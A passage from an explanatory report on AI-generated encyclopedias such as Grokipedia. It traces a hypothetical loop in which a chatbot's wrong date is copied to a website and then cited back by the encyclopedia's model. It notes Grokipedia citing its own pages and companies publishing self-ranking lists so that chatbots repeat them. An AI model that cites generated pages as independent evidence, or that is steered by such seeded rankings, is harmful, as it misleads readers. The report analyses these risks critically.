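2. Someone asks a chatbot for the year. The chatbot finds the encyclopedia page, answers "1920" and cites it.
3. That person puts the date on a local history website without mentioning where it came from.
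4. The encyclopedia's model later looks for sources on the school, finds the local history website and adds it as a footnote.

The page now has a real, relevant source that gives the same date. A program that compares claims with their citations would mark the date as supported. So would an audit that searched the wider web, because it would find a second website that appears independent. The error is also harder to remove, because if an editor deletes the date from the encyclopedia, the model may restore it from the local history website at the next update.

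Each part of this circle is known to be possible. Models guess, as earlier sections explained, and chatbots cite generated pages. Grokipedia has cited its own pages and conversations with Grok as evidence. But a citation from one Grokipedia page to another is not necessarily circular, because the second page may rest on a good source. No published study appears to have followed a false claim from a generated page to another website and back, and nobody knows how often this happens.

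The circle is hard to detect because of the third step, where the person who copies the date doesn't record where it came from. To prove a case, a researcher would need dated copies of every page involved. Grokipedia's readers could not see past versions of its articles when Tuquero examined the site, and chatbot answers are usually private. A lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

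Allaham and Diakopoulos cite reports of companies that publish AI-generated lists of the best products with their own brand in first place, hoping that chatbots will repeat the ranking. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge*, Taha Yasseri, who helped compare Grokipedia's news sources with Wikipedia's, warns that citing sites like Grokipedia can reinforce errors and biases, particularly when "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

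A source published before October 2025 can't have taken its information from Grokipedia, although it may have copied a mistake from somewhere else. For a newer source, a reader can look for signs of independent knowledge, such as a photograph of the school's foundation stone or a reference to its archives. Two websites that give the same date without supporting details count as two pieces of evidence only if they got it separately.

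### When people act on an error

There appears to be no well-documented case of someone being harmed because they or someone else acted on a false entry in an AI-generated encyclopedia. DiResta and Robertson suggest that false entries could damage people's reputations. For instance, an employer might read a false biography and decide not to interview the person it describes. DiResta and Robertson do not report that this has happened to anyone.

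The invented references in conference papers are the closest documented example of people acting on false machine-written reference material. Researchers included them in their submissions, and reviewers let them through. They probably came from writing tools rather than an encyclopedia, and the immediate harm was limited to wasted time and less trustworthy papers.

Harm from a wrong encyclopedia entry would usually be hard to see. An employer who rejected a job applicant because of a wrong entry would believe the decision was sound, and the applicant would not know the reason for it. Someone who repeats a wrong date may never learn that it was wrong. Cases are most likely to become public when the victim is well known, the error is absurd or a court becomes involved, and these may differ from the typical case.

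Even a proven case would be little evidence of how common such harm is. That depends on how many people see the false claim, how many believe it and how many act on it. Suppose 1,000 people a month open a page with a serious error, one in ten reads the sentence with the error, half of those believe it and one in 50 of the believers acts on it. One person a month would then act on the error. If nobody opened the page, nobody would act on the error unless a chatbot repeated the claim. Researchers have estimates of visits to Grokipedia as a whole, but not of the other quantities in this calculation.
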